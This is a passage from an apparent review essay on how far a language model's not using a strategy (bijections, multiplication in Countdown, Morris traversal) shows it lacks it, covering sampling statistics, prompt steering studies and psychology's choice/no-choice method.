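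A revised version expanded the material to 192,212 traces from 18 models and 1,346 from people, with 30 matched problems for direct comparison. The first version had emphasised that models use a narrower range of elements on ill-structured problems, such as moral dilemmas and open-ended design tasks, although success on those problems was associated with a wider range. But on the matched problems, people narrowed their range even more than models did. Human traces contained 41% fewer elements on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones, and model traces contained 26% fewer.

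On ill-structured problems, people did slightly more to manage their goals and assess their own limits, while models did less of both. Models also checked their work much less, but people checked about as much as before. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work through training on problems with verifiable answers, so they check less when there is nothing to recompute.

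Part of the difference may come from how the traces were made. In the first version's recordings, people could search the web and take notes, and had to say aloud what they were doing. One participant, asked to design a healthcare reform, judged a search result to be reliable because it came from a university. That counts as evaluating a source, which a model without web access has no occasion to do. People also leave unspoken many steps that a model writes down, so an element missing from a human trace isn't strong evidence that the person didn't use it. The study analysed open-weight models because companies such as OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning. The Decoder notes that the findings may not apply to those companies' models.

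Kargupta and colleagues then tried to get models to use the underused elements. For each type of problem, they identified the sequence of elements most associated with successful traces and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions. On diagnosis problems, for example, successful traces tended to pick out the relevant facts before building a solution, while typical traces started building straight away. In the revised version, 15 models attempted 50 problems of each of 11 types, with and without these instructions. Each model had previously got half of its problems right and the other half wrong.

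The most accurate third of the models improved from 59.0% to 64.3%. Their gain was largest on ill-structured problems, at 9.7 percentage points, and reached 18.8 points on dilemmas. The middle third hardly changed, and the weakest third lost 3.6 points. The first version's widely quoted gains of up to 60% look larger because they are relative changes for particular models and problem types. Kargupta and colleagues conclude that capable models have the elements that predict success but don't use them unprompted, and that weaker models can't follow a complicated plan while solving the problem.

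The improvement is evidence against a simple lack of ability in the stronger models, but it could have other explanations. Any detailed instruction to plan might have helped, whatever order of elements it prescribed. The dilemmas are also hard to grade. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the reference answers for problems without a verifiable solution, and the same model writes the instructions in the revised version. If the revision kept those reference answers, the instructions may have made the models' answers more like Claude's without making them better. The Decoder also says it is unclear whether the guidance brings out latent abilities or mainly helps models retrieve patterns from their training.

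### Rules that no model had seen

The International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, provides a test without the risk that models have already seen the solutions. In a typical problem, contestants get a few sentences in a language they have probably never encountered, along with translations. They work out the language's rules and use them to translate new sentences. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 contest before they were published.

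Members of the contest's jury graded five systems without knowing which was which, using the same rubrics as for the students. The rubrics award separate points for correct answers and for the explanation, with a criterion for each main rule the solver should find. The list of rules is in effect a reference set, although it covers what a solver should discover, not how to discover it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal. The two systems from the open competition, which had to run on one modest graphics processor within 30 minutes, scored in the range of the bottom 5% of contestants.

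Earlier studies all found that even the best models did poorly on such puzzles. Perhaps the models in those studies couldn't infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language, but extending that conclusion to Claude Opus 4.8 would have been wrong. Sánchez and colleagues infer that the leading proprietary models have caught up on this task. They also found that any prior knowledge the models had of the languages didn't help significantly. A high jury score still doesn't show that a model found the rules as a contestant would, because the rubric gives credit for a correct rule however the solver found it.

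Similar caution applies to the low scores. The organisers' baseline used Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, and scored 9.40 on an automatic measure that combines exact matches with partial overlap. The best outside entry used the same model and scored 19.79. Sánchez and colleagues attribute such improvements to better ways of generating text and handling the output, so much of the baseline's failure came from how the organisers ran the model. Automatic scoring ranked the graded systems in the same order as the jury but scored the weak ones about 13 points too high, so it can also understate how much a system missed.

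### Why the comparisons disagree about what is missing

In all three studies that examine how models reach their answers, models tend to use a familiar method even when another is available. Steering a model away from that method can lower its accuracy. Claude solved seven fewer of Yang and colleagues' problems when it had to give several strategies, and the weaker models in Kargupta and colleagues' study did worse with instructions than without. A model may therefore leave out a strategy partly because its default method is the one it can carry out most reliably.

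Yang and colleagues found 42 strategies that none of their four models produced, whereas Kargupta and colleagues found nearly all of their 28 elements in model traces. These results are compatible because the two studies describe reasoning at different levels of detail. A model can break problems into parts, generalise and work backwards, and still never cut a particular hexagon into 48 triangles. The more specifically a method is described, the easier it is for a model or a person never to use it.

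The researchers also draw different conclusions from similar gaps. Yang and colleagues treat unused strategies as a sign of limited flexibility, while Kargupta and colleagues treat underused elements as abilities that the right instructions can bring out. Only Kargupta and colleagues tried to bring out what was missing and measured the effect on accuracy. Yang and colleagues asked for more strategies, but never asked a model to use a specific one of the 42.

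## How strongly does absence point to ignorance?

Suppose a model answers the cube problem 100 times, always correctly and always by cases. A model without the bijection would do this, but so might a model that has it. The less often such a model normally uses the bijection, the less surprising that would be.

### The calculation

A model with use rate u leaves the strategy out of one sample with probability 1 − u, and out of n independent samples with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. *CITE* (2026), a paper on when to stop sampling a language model, uses the same expression for an answer that hasn't appeared yet. Bayes' rule turns it into the probability that the model has the strategy. If the evaluator gave that a probability of p before sampling, then after n samples without the strategy it is

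p(1 − u)ⁿ / [p(1 − u)ⁿ + 1 − p].

The formula assumes that a model without the strategy never produces it, and that the evaluator would have recognised it. With p = 50% and n = 100, it gives:

| Use rate, if the model has the strategy | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Probability that the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| 5% or 0.1%, equally likely | 45.5% | 31% |

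In the last row, almost all of the remaining 31% comes from the possibility that the model uses the bijection in 0.1% of its answers, because the 100 samples are strong evidence against a use rate of 5% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

The number of samples needed depends on u. Getting the probability that the model has the bijection below 5% takes 58 samples if the use rate is 5%, and nearly 3,000 if it is 0.1%. The evaluator doesn't know u, so the conclusion rests largely on a guess about it. If every use rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, 100 samples leave only a 1% probability that the model has the bijection. That assumption is hard to believe because it implies that only one strategy in a hundred has a use rate below 1%. Suppose instead that the use rate is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in a million and 100%, such as 1% to 10% or 10%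 to 100%. Then 100 samples leave a 38% probability, and even 10,000 leave 23%.

The starting probability matters as well. An evaluator who knows that the bijection is on a public solutions page might start with a 90% probability that the model knows it. If a model that knows the bijection uses it in 0.1% of samples, 100 samples without it lower that probability only to 89%.

Kaur (2026), of the security company APIsec's research lab, applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that when harmful outputs are rare, a test that finds none is almost no evidence about whether the model can produce them, however many prompts the test contains. This is roughly right when n is small compared with 1/u, but too strong in general, since an evaluator does learn something from 3,000 samples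 about a strategy with a use rate of 0.1%. Kaur recommends drawing the behaviour out more effectively instead of adding prompts. If a procedure brings out the bijection nine times in ten from a model that has it, one failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to 9%, and a second failure lowers it to 1%.

### How rare can a known strategy be?

A use rate of 0.1% is plausible, because models do have success rates that low. In a leg-counting task described in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a model solved 4% of the questions with one attempt at each and 40% with 1,024 attempts at each. It must therefore have had a low success rate on many of the questions it could solve. The answers are numbers, so some of the extra successes may have been lucky guesses.

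Luck is a less likely explanation when the missing item is a step in an argument. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares physics derivations by a model before and after reinforcement learning. In 122 cases, one version's derivation seemed to lack a step that the other's contained. In 101 of those cases, the step appeared among four more samples from the version that seemed to lack it. Some of these gaps were probably never real, because an author who checked a random sample upheld only 19 of the 45 missing steps on which they reached a decision. Either way, one derivation was a poor guide to what the model could write. More samples don't always fill the gap, though. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) took 512 samples per problem from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these still fell far short of the known solutions in several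 tasks.

A model can also fail a problem in every sample and then solve it later in training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows 265 mathematics problems that a model got wrong in all 256 samples. Later in training, the model solved 70 of them at least once in another 256 samples. It solved many of the 70 only once, which could reflect a small success rate that it had all along. It solved others repeatedly, which is harder to attribute to chance, so training may have improved its success rate on those problems.

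The most direct evidence that a model can contain knowledge it almost never outputs comes from factual questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and drew 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones based on the model's internal state as it processed them. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 answers was correct.

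The classifier may sometimes have picked up on something other than the fact, such as how familiar a name was. Recognising a correct answer is also easier than producing one, and an author's name is much simpler than a mathematical strategy. The result therefore doesn't show that models store whole proofs that they never produce, but it is a reason not to assume that even 1,000 samples reveal everything a model has stored.

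### What a run without the strategy rules out

Evaluators who don't want to guess at the use rate u can instead calculate which rates are too high to fit the data. Setting (1 − u)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for u gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 samples without a bijection, the 95% upper limit on its use rate is about 3%. A model with a higher rate would produce at least one bijection in more than 95% of sets of 100 samples.

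The upper limits on how often a model uses an unseen strategy are often high. Similar triangles never appeared in Hu and colleagues' 32 samples on the triangle problem, but the model could still use them in up to 9% of its correct solutions. This limit doesn't cover incorrect solutions. Gemini missed 16 reference strategies in all three of Yang and colleagues' runs, but each could still have up to a 63% chance of appearing in a single run.

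The limit has to be looser still when an evaluator checks many strategies and then reports whichever ones are missing. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that, with M strategies, ln(M/0.05)/n is a safe limit for all of them at once. For the five triangle strategies and 32 samples, that is 14%. Colombi and colleagues also warn against counting only the missing strategies in M, because which ones are missing depends on the data.

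The rule does not distinguish a use rate of 1% from a use rate of zero, and only zero would fit ignorance. A strategy with a use rate of 1% is absent from 37% of sets of 100 samples. Two evaluators who each draw 100 samples from the same model will therefore disagree 46% of the time about whether the strategy is missing. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) describes the same instability in labels of how hard a problem is for a model, where the same problem, if it is near the cut-off, can fall on different sides of it in two evaluations.

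The rule also doesn't cover other prompts. As Kaur points out, a measured rate depends on the combination of model, elicitation method, scoring rule and sampling settings. Suppose one wording in ten makes a model use the bijection half the time, and the other nine never do. The average use rate across wordings is 5%. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and draws 100 samples has a 90% chance of seeing no bijection. An evaluator who draws one sample from each of 100 randomly chosen wordings has a 0.6% chance of seeing none. If both start with even odds that the model has the bijection and then see none, the probability that it does falls to 47% for the first evaluator and 0.6% for the second.

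### Estimating what hasn't appeared yet

Ecologists face a related problem when they estimate how many species their traps have missed. Their main clue is the species they caught only once. The traps nearly missed these, so they probably missed others like them. The Good–Turing estimator estimates the probability that the next catch is a new species by dividing the number of species caught exactly once by the size of the sample. If 97 of 100 solutions to the cube problem use casework and the other three use three different strategies, the chance that the next solution uses a strategy not yet seen is about 3%.

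A related formula predicts how many new types would turn up if the sample were doubled. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) credits it to Good and Toulmin (1956). If n₁ is the number of types seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on, the prediction is n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − …. When the sample more than doubles, the later terms become so large that the prediction swings wildly, so statisticians use smoothed versions that give those terms less weight.

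Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version to estimate how many theorems models know but didn't state. They sent each of nine models the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorem names and encouraging rare ones. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each one appeared. From those counts they predicted how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many additional samples.

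Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 120 theorems out of an estimated total of 201, and DeepSeek-V3 named 148 out of an estimated 241. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189). Li and colleagues conclude that ranking models by their output so far can be misleading.

The totals are hard to accept as measures of knowledge. The estimate for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was 1,331 theorems, more than six times the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude probably repeated the same theorems in list after list. If so, the method measures how varied a model's lists are under that prompt, and a model can know a theorem but almost never list it. Li and colleagues found that the totals changed with the wording of the prompt, the number of names requested and the temperature, which controls how random the draws are.

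Extrapolating to 100 times the observed sample is another weakness. Li and colleagues checked their predictions by hiding up to three quarters of the responses and predicting what those contained. The predictions were close, but this tests extrapolation only to three times the observed sample. According to *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022), smoothed estimators are provably reliable up to a factor of about log n, and no estimator can do better in general. With at most 600,000 names per model, that factor is about 13.

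With a fixed number of terms, the smoothed formula levels off whatever the data are, so the plateau that Li and colleagues note at a factor of around 80 doesn't show that the models had few theorems left to produce. A few wrongly verified names could also shift the estimate noticeably at that range. In the version of the formula that worked best for most models, each theorem seen exactly once adds about 8 to the estimated number of unseen theorems, and each one seen exactly twice subtracts about 26.

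Names within a list of 20 aren't independent draws either, since a model that has just written "Pythagorean theorem" is unlikely to write it again in the same list. This dependence may matter less than the long extrapolation. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) allows species to depend on one another and finds that Good and Toulmin's estimator is still close to the best possible, provided the new sample is no larger than the old one.

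For the cube towers, even a perfect estimate of the number of unseen strategies wouldn't show whether the bijection is one of them. An estimate of the total probability of everything unseen also can't distinguish one fairly common strategy from many very rare ones, as Colombi and colleagues observe. And if all 100 solutions use casework, no strategy appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, even though by the rule of three the bijection could have a use rate of up to 3%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that naming a theorem isn't the same as understanding it, and they leave counting proof techniques as an open problem.

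### When the model needs the missing strategy

Absence is much better evidence of ignorance when the model gets the answer wrong because it didn't use a strategy. The evidence is strongest when the model's default strategy fails, the missing strategy would have succeeded, and the model doesn't try it under any of a wide range of prompts.

Each part makes a low use rate less plausible for a model that has the strategy. Casework solves the cube problem reliably, so a model could have the bijection and almost never use it without losing accuracy. On counting problems with too many cases for casework, RLVR will have rewarded whatever worked, and a model whose casework is failing can switch to another idea partway through an answer. If the model has the bijection, a use rate of 20% on such a problem might be a reasonable guess. Twenty samples without a bijection would then lower the probability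 that the model has it from 50% to about 1%. On the cube problem, with a use rate of 0.1%, the same twenty samples would lower it only to 49.5%.

This reasoning depends on the model detecting that its default has failed. If it miscounts the cases and gets a plausible number, nothing prompts it to try another method, so the failure doesn't raise the rate at which it uses the missing strategy. The model may also have the strategy but not recognise that it applies, so the prompts should vary. Evaluators need to confirm that the model's answer length and tools allow the strategy, and they should count failed attempts at it.

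Few published comparisons come close to this standard. All four models in Yang and colleagues' study never used 42 of the strategies but solved nearly every problem without them, so the absence of those strategies is weak evidence that the models didn't know them.

### Puzzles that need multiplication

An arithmetic game called Countdown meets more of these conditions. The player must reach a target by combining three or four given numbers, using each exactly once. For example, the only way to get 44 from 2, 4 and 26 is 2 × (26 − 4), apart from reordering the factors. A program can list every valid solution to such a puzzle, so we can be certain which operations it requires.

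In *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, Gupta trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on these puzzles with a form of RLVR. The paper is the final report for a Stanford course, and most of its training variants were run only once. Gupta tested five trained versions of the model on 50 puzzles, sampling each version 64 times per puzzle, for a total of 320 attempts at each. All five versions failed every attempt at 11 of the puzzles, all of which require multiplication or division. Of the 23 puzzles that every version solved at least half the time, 22 have a solution that uses only addition and subtraction.

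Despite those numbers, the model can use multiplication and division. The main version used one or the other in 11.2% of its correct answers, and one of the 23 reliably solved puzzles can't be solved without them. Even on the 11 failures, between 1.7% and 4.3% of attempts included one of the two operations, depending on the version.

Gupta therefore concludes more narrowly that the model can do a single division but can't build it into the longer expression that a solution needs. One example supports this well. To get 15 from 28, 32, 39 and 96, a player can subtract 28 from 32 to get 4, divide 96 by 4 to get 24, and subtract 24 from 39. The model instead divided 96 by 32 and got a final answer of 14. It seems to have looked for a division among the numbers it was given, without first making a new number to divide by.

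Another of Gupta's examples is weaker. The target is 82 and the numbers are 1, 39, 78 and 83. The model tried (83 − 1) − (78/39), which is 80. Changing one sign gives (83 + 1) − (78/39), which is 82. The failed attempt already places the division inside a longer expression with the same number of steps as a correct answer, so the model's error was its choice of sign.

The failed puzzles with four numbers also had fewer valid solutions, 8 on average compared with 111 for the reliably solved ones, so a model searching by trial and error was much less likely to find one. Multiplication and a shortage of solutions go together in this set, so the data can't fully separate their effects.

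The sampling settings may also have hidden some attempts. Gupta used a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and a cut-off that keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined 95%. If the model gives "+" a probability of 98% at some point and "×" 2%, the cut-off removes "×" completely, so its use rate at that point is zero however many samples are drawn.

Gupta reports that the model never tried multiplication on the puzzle with 2, 4 and 26, but only 89 of the 384 attempts across six conditions had a readable answer. In training, nearly all unreadable attempts had run out of space in the middle of a search, and a search can include a multiplication that never reaches a final answer. Finding no multiplication in 89 attempts also isn't especially surprising for one of 11 failed puzzles. At the main version's average multiplication rate for those puzzles, 3.1%, any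 one of them would have about a 6% chance of showing none.

Gupta tried to fix this by further training the model on 4,012 of its own correct answers that contained multiplication or division. On the failed puzzles, the share of attempts with either operation rose only from 3.1% to 3.7%, and the model still solved none of them. Doubling the space for each answer didn't help either, which suggests the model wasn't simply running out of space, although it had learned to work within the shorter limit. The extra training increased the use of these operations too little to test what the model would do if it multiplied often. Gupta also didn't tell the model which operation to use or give it a useful intermediate step such as 32 − 28 = 4, so we don't know whether it could have solved the puzzles with that help.

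## How far does the prompt decide which strategy appears?

One added sentence in a prompt can take an algorithm from none of a model's programs to all of them. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, asked models to write a function that lists the items in a binary tree, where each item has up to two branches leading to further items. The function has to list everything on an item's left branch, then the item itself, then everything on its right branch. There are three main ways to do this:

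- Recursion: the function calls itself on each branch, and the computer keeps track of where to return.
- An explicit stack: the program keeps its own list of the items it has to come back to.
- Morris traversal: the program temporarily adds links to the tree that lead back to those items, so it needs almost no extra memory.

When the prompt contained only the task, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each wrote 20 programs, and all of them used recursion. When Narula and colleagues added that the code would run on devices with very little memory, both models used Morris traversal all 20 times. An evaluator who sent only the first prompt would have seen no Morris traversal and wrongly listed it as missing from both models.

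### The steering effect

The sentence about memory is a cue, and its steering effect is the difference it makes to an algorithm's share of the programs, in percentage points:

steering effect = P(algorithm | task, cue) − P(algorithm | task, comparison cue)

The comparison prompt can contain a different cue or none. For tree traversal, cues that set a priority for the code gave these shares:

| Priority in the prompt | Recursion | Explicit stack | Morris traversal |
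|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| None | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Correctness | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Time | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Space | 0% | 34% | 66% |

Each row pools 35 programs from 15 model configurations, and every program passed its tests. Changing the priority from space to readability shifts the use of recursion by 89 points.

The main experiment had 46,535 runs on 11 programming tasks. Eight were textbook tasks, such as computing Fibonacci numbers, and three were closer to everyday work, such as limiting how many requests a server accepts. A program identified each algorithm from the structure of the code, including its loops, recursion and data structures. In a check of 100 solutions, 87% of its labels were right, and its accuracy was about 95% for tree traversal and 82% for evaluating arithmetic expressions. It could not classify 5.2% of all solutions.

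Narula and colleagues grouped the cues by kind, such as persona, priority or project type. For each combination of model, task and kind of cue, they recorded the largest difference in any algorithm's share between two cues. They ran each prompt five times on five commercially hosted models, which gave 930 combinations. The median difference was 40 percentage points and the mean was 50. The median for individual models ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 100 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

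Taking the largest difference between cues from so few runs exaggerates the effect of the cue. If a model used a second algorithm in 20% of its programs whatever the cue, then with five cues and five independent runs of each, the largest difference between two cues would average about 39 percentage points by chance alone. But the real runs of each cue varied much less than in this example. The classifier found no more than one algorithm in about five out of six sets of five runs, so chance can't explain most of the large differences.

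The runs were so consistent partly because Narula and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always take the most probable token. At that setting, a cue that changes an algorithm from slightly less likely than its rival to slightly more likely can raise its share from 0% to 100%. Like Gupta's low temperature, this setting can also hide a strategy that would be fairly common at an ordinary temperature. Narula and colleagues found large swings at higher temperatures too, but they ran each prompt only once at those settings. With one run per prompt, any difference counts as 100 points, so the extra randomness alone can raise the average swing.

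The shares also include programs that failed their tests. This makes no difference for tree traversal, but when the prompt for the server task emphasised memory, only 11% passed. The cue changed which algorithm the models attempted, but it didn't necessarily change which correct solutions they produced.

### Cues with no bearing on the task

A request to save memory is a good reason to use Morris traversal, and a competent programmer would respond to it too. Team names, project names, colours and random identifiers are not good reasons to change strategy, but Narula and colleagues found a mean swing of 26 points from such cues. The mean was 67 points for personas, project types, imported code libraries and priorities.

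The 26 points are an average of the largest swings, not the typical effect of adding a team name on an algorithm's share. In more than half of the combinations, these cues made no difference. They also came in groups of nine or ten, counting the prompt with no cue, while the more meaningful kinds had five or six. A single unusual program among 45 or 50 could therefore produce a 20-point swing. Some of the effect may be real, but we can't tell how much from this part of the experiment.

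Narula and colleagues also report that prompts without any cue often gave more variety than prompts with an irrelevant identifier. In the Fibonacci task, 35% of programs written without a cue used the common method of storing only the last two numbers, compared with 68–84% of those written with an identifier. They infer that even a meaningless label pushes models towards conventional solutions. But these figures pool several models, so the variety may come mostly from differences between models. When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each wrote 20 Fibonacci programs without a cue, all 40 used this method.

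*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) provides better evidence that irrelevant changes matter, with more samples and newer models. The study gave people and three models small puzzles with several correct answers, and sampled each model 100 times per puzzle. For ten Sudoku and Minesweeper boards, it also tested an upside-down version, which has the same correct answers once they are mapped back. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the flipped boards had almost no overlap with its answers to the originals. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also changed most of their answers, while people changed far fewer.

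As with the eight queens, a different answer doesn't have to mean a different strategy. A solver that always scans from the top will find a different square first when the board is upside down. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, similarly found that reversing the order in which a puzzle lists its values changes which solution models favour. In both studies, an evaluator who takes 100 samples of one layout can miss a solution that the model gives almost every time with another layout.

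### Thinking step by step

The best-known example of a prompt bringing out a missing method concerns a general way of working more than a strategy for one problem. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 arithmetic word problems without worked examples. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, it answered 17.7% correctly. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised that to 78.7%. On GSM8K, which is harder, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

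Kojima and colleagues always took the most probable token, so repeating the original prompt would have produced the same answer and not revealed this ability. The exact wording also mattered. They tried 16 sentences on MultiArith, and the model scored only 57.5% with "Let's think" and 13.1% with "It's a beautiful day", which was below its score with the original prompt. Someone who had tried just one or two weak variations could easily have concluded that the model couldn't reason through such problems.

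The original prompt also influenced the model's strategy, because it ended with words such as "The answer is", which encourage an immediate number. So the experiment compared a cue to work through the problem with a cue to answer immediately, and the second cue helped create the apparent gap. But a cue can't supply an ability a model lacks, and the cue to work through the problem did little for the smaller models that Kojima and colleagues tested.

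Later models usually work through such problems without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of prompting three of these models.

The same sentence raised GSM8K accuracy from 67.3% to 81.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, but only from 83.8% to 86.1% for Mathstral, a small model specialised in mathematics. Worked examples from GSM8K lowered Mathstral's accuracy to 74.2% at best. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the style of the examples distracts a model from the problem.

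Asking for step-by-step reasoning does even less for reasoning models, which developers train to write long working before they answer. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this on 198 hard science questions in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. The request raised scores by about 3 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and lowered them by about 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while answers took 20–80% longer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a prompt that makes reasoning models skip their long working, so even a habit made automatic by training can disappear from the output.

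### Are prompt effects just noise?

Some researchers regard differences in results between prompts as a nuisance to average out, or as a product of bad scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the versions under a rigid scoring method, but only 0.005 when a language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning.

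Evaluators who label strategies can also mistake a different name for a different algorithm. In a further 120 runs, Narula and colleagues told models which algorithm to use. Only 73 programs counted as compliant when labels had to match exactly, but 118 did when different names for the same algorithm were treated as equivalent.

Better scoring doesn't remove the prompt's effect on strategies, though, because Hua and colleagues measured whether answers were right, not how models reached them. Accuracy can stay the same when the method changes. All the tree programs passed their tests, both when 89% of them used recursion and when none did.

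Averaging a strategy's use rate across prompts makes sense when the differences between prompts are arbitrary, such as a change of team name, and the aim is to estimate how often the strategy appears in ordinary use. The prompts have to resemble what users send, in roughly the right proportions, or the average won't reflect ordinary use.

An average can be misleading when a particular kind of prompt brings the strategy out. One of Narula and colleagues' tasks was to evaluate an arithmetic expression such as "2 + 3 × 4". Python's eval function is a shortcut for this, but it runs any text as code, which is dangerous if the text comes from an attacker. Models used eval in 70% of programs when the prompt described the project as a prototype and in 6% when it described a job interview. The average across the five contexts, including no context, is 23%. An evaluator who saw only that average couldn't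 tell that most of the prototypes contain the shortcut, and one who tested only the interview prompt might have missed it.

*State of What Art?* (2024) recommends averaging performance over many prompts to measure robustness, and comparing each model's performance on its own best prompt to choose a model for a particular product. A claim that a model never uses a strategy depends most on the highest rate at which the model uses it under any reasonable prompt, because a single prompt that reliably elicits the strategy refutes the claim.

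### Varying the prompt as a test

Researchers have not established how many prompts to try. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) used about 40 per task to test embedding models, called that a relatively small sample, and did not determine the best number. Hua and colleagues got similar results with 12 prompts and with more than 100 on one benchmark. However, a set large enough to measure accuracy could still omit the one prompt that brings out a rare strategy.

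The choice of prompts matters at least as much as their number. Wang and colleagues found that neither a human persona nor a higher setting for reasoning effort consistently made models' solutions more varied. For the cube problem, a sensible spread would include:

- the bare problem, with no worked example
- changes that shouldn't matter, such as flags in place of cubes or the colours in a different order
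- reasons to look for another method, such as asking for the shortest solution or one that would still be practical with twenty colours
- requests for a solution that doesn't split into cases

None of these reveals the bijection. With five wordings of each kind and ten samples per wording, the evaluator would have 200 answers. If the bijection appears in none of the answers, its average use rate across the 20 wordings is probably below 1.5%, although it could be as high as 26% for any single wording.

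If the bijection appears, a person should read the solution, because a classifier that checks hundreds of answers will probably mislabel a few. The evaluator should then draw new samples with the successful wording to estimate how often the model uses the bijection, since the best result from 20 small sets of samples is probably partly due to chance. If the bijection doesn't appear, the evaluator should state the conditions in the claim, for example "no bijection in ten samples of each of these 20 prompts at temperature 1".

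Even a varied set of prompts may leave some strategies unused. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, found that 24 code-writing models captured about 31% of the algorithmic diversity of human programs by default and about 70% with the best method for encouraging variety. The models could lack the remaining algorithms, or need a more specific cue to produce them.

Naming a strategy in the prompt is the most specific cue, and it can affect whether the model succeeds with the strategy as well as whether it tries it. When the prompt cast GPT-5 as a computer science professor, it tried to compute Fibonacci numbers by matrix exponentiation, a fast method that repeatedly squares a small grid of numbers, in four of five runs, and all five programs failed. When Narula and colleagues asked for matrix exponentiation by name, all five programs used it and passed. Naming worked less well for Morris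 traversal, where GPT-5 wrote an explicit stack instead in two of five runs. Narula and colleagues suggest that the algorithm is at the edge of what GPT-5 can do, but the other three runs show that GPT-5 doesn't lack it.

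## Does the model have the strategy but prefer another?

Psychologists faced this question with children. In 1966 John Flavell and two colleagues gave children pictures to remember and watched for signs that they were rehearsing, or repeating the names to themselves. Five- and six-year-olds almost never did, while older children did so more often. Rehearsal may not have helped the younger children, or it may have helped but they didn't do it unless someone prompted them. Psychologists call the second case a production deficiency, because the child can use the strategy but doesn't produce it.

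Researchers can separate these two cases by getting children who don't rehearse to do so, but not just by watching them. If the children then remember more pictures, they were able to use the strategy but weren't using it. In 1967 Flavell and two other colleagues published a study comparing spontaneous rehearsal with rehearsal induced by the experimenters.

The absence of rehearsal in the original study was also less complete than it looked. *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)* (Crepaldi, 2021) reports that when several laboratories repeated the experiment, a substantial share of the five- and six-year-olds rehearsed aloud at least some of the time. Both studies counted only rehearsal that an observer could notice, so a child who rehearsed silently would have counted as not rehearsing. Similarly, a model that uses an idea without writing it down would appear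 not to use it.

### Free choice and imposed strategies

The choice/no-choice method extends this comparison to several strategies. Siegler and Lemaire (1997) used it to study arithmetic in *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication*. In the choice trials, people solve each problem however they like, so their choices show which strategies they favour. In the no-choice trials, the experimenter imposes one strategy on every problem, which gives an unbiased estimate of how well that strategy works.

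Free choice alone gives a biased estimate of how well each strategy works, because people use different strategies on different problems, and a model would too. Suppose a model solves 50 easy and 50 hard counting problems. It uses a bijection on 10 of the easy ones and gets 9 right, or 90%. It uses casework on the other 90 and gets 63 right, or 70%. Casework could still be the more accurate method on easy problems. If it was right on 38 of its 40 easy problems and 25 of the 50 hard ones, its accuracy on the easy ones was 95%. The model never tried the bijection on the hard problems, so its accuracy there is unknown. Making the model use each method on all 100 problems would settle which one works better.

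For a model, the design needs three kinds of prompt. One leaves the strategy open, one names the missing strategy, and one forbids the default without saying what to use in its place. For a model that always counts the cube towers by cases when left alone, the results could be read like this:

| Told to use a bijection | Told not to use cases | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Uses a bijection | It has the bijection and favours casework |
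| Succeeds | Finds no other method | It can carry out a bijection but doesn't find one |
| Fails | Finds no other method | It can't carry out a bijection, or the prompt didn't help enough |

Saying that a model "favours" or "prefers" a strategy means only that it uses that strategy more often than another it also has, not that it weighed the two.

Evaluators can start every trial in a new conversation, so one request doesn't accidentally cue the next. Psychologists can't do this with children, because a child who has just learned to rehearse will remember the lesson in the next trial. The main difficulty is checking that the model did what the prompt asked. If the prompt bans casework, a reader would have to spot disguised casework, such as GPT-5.4's subtraction method.

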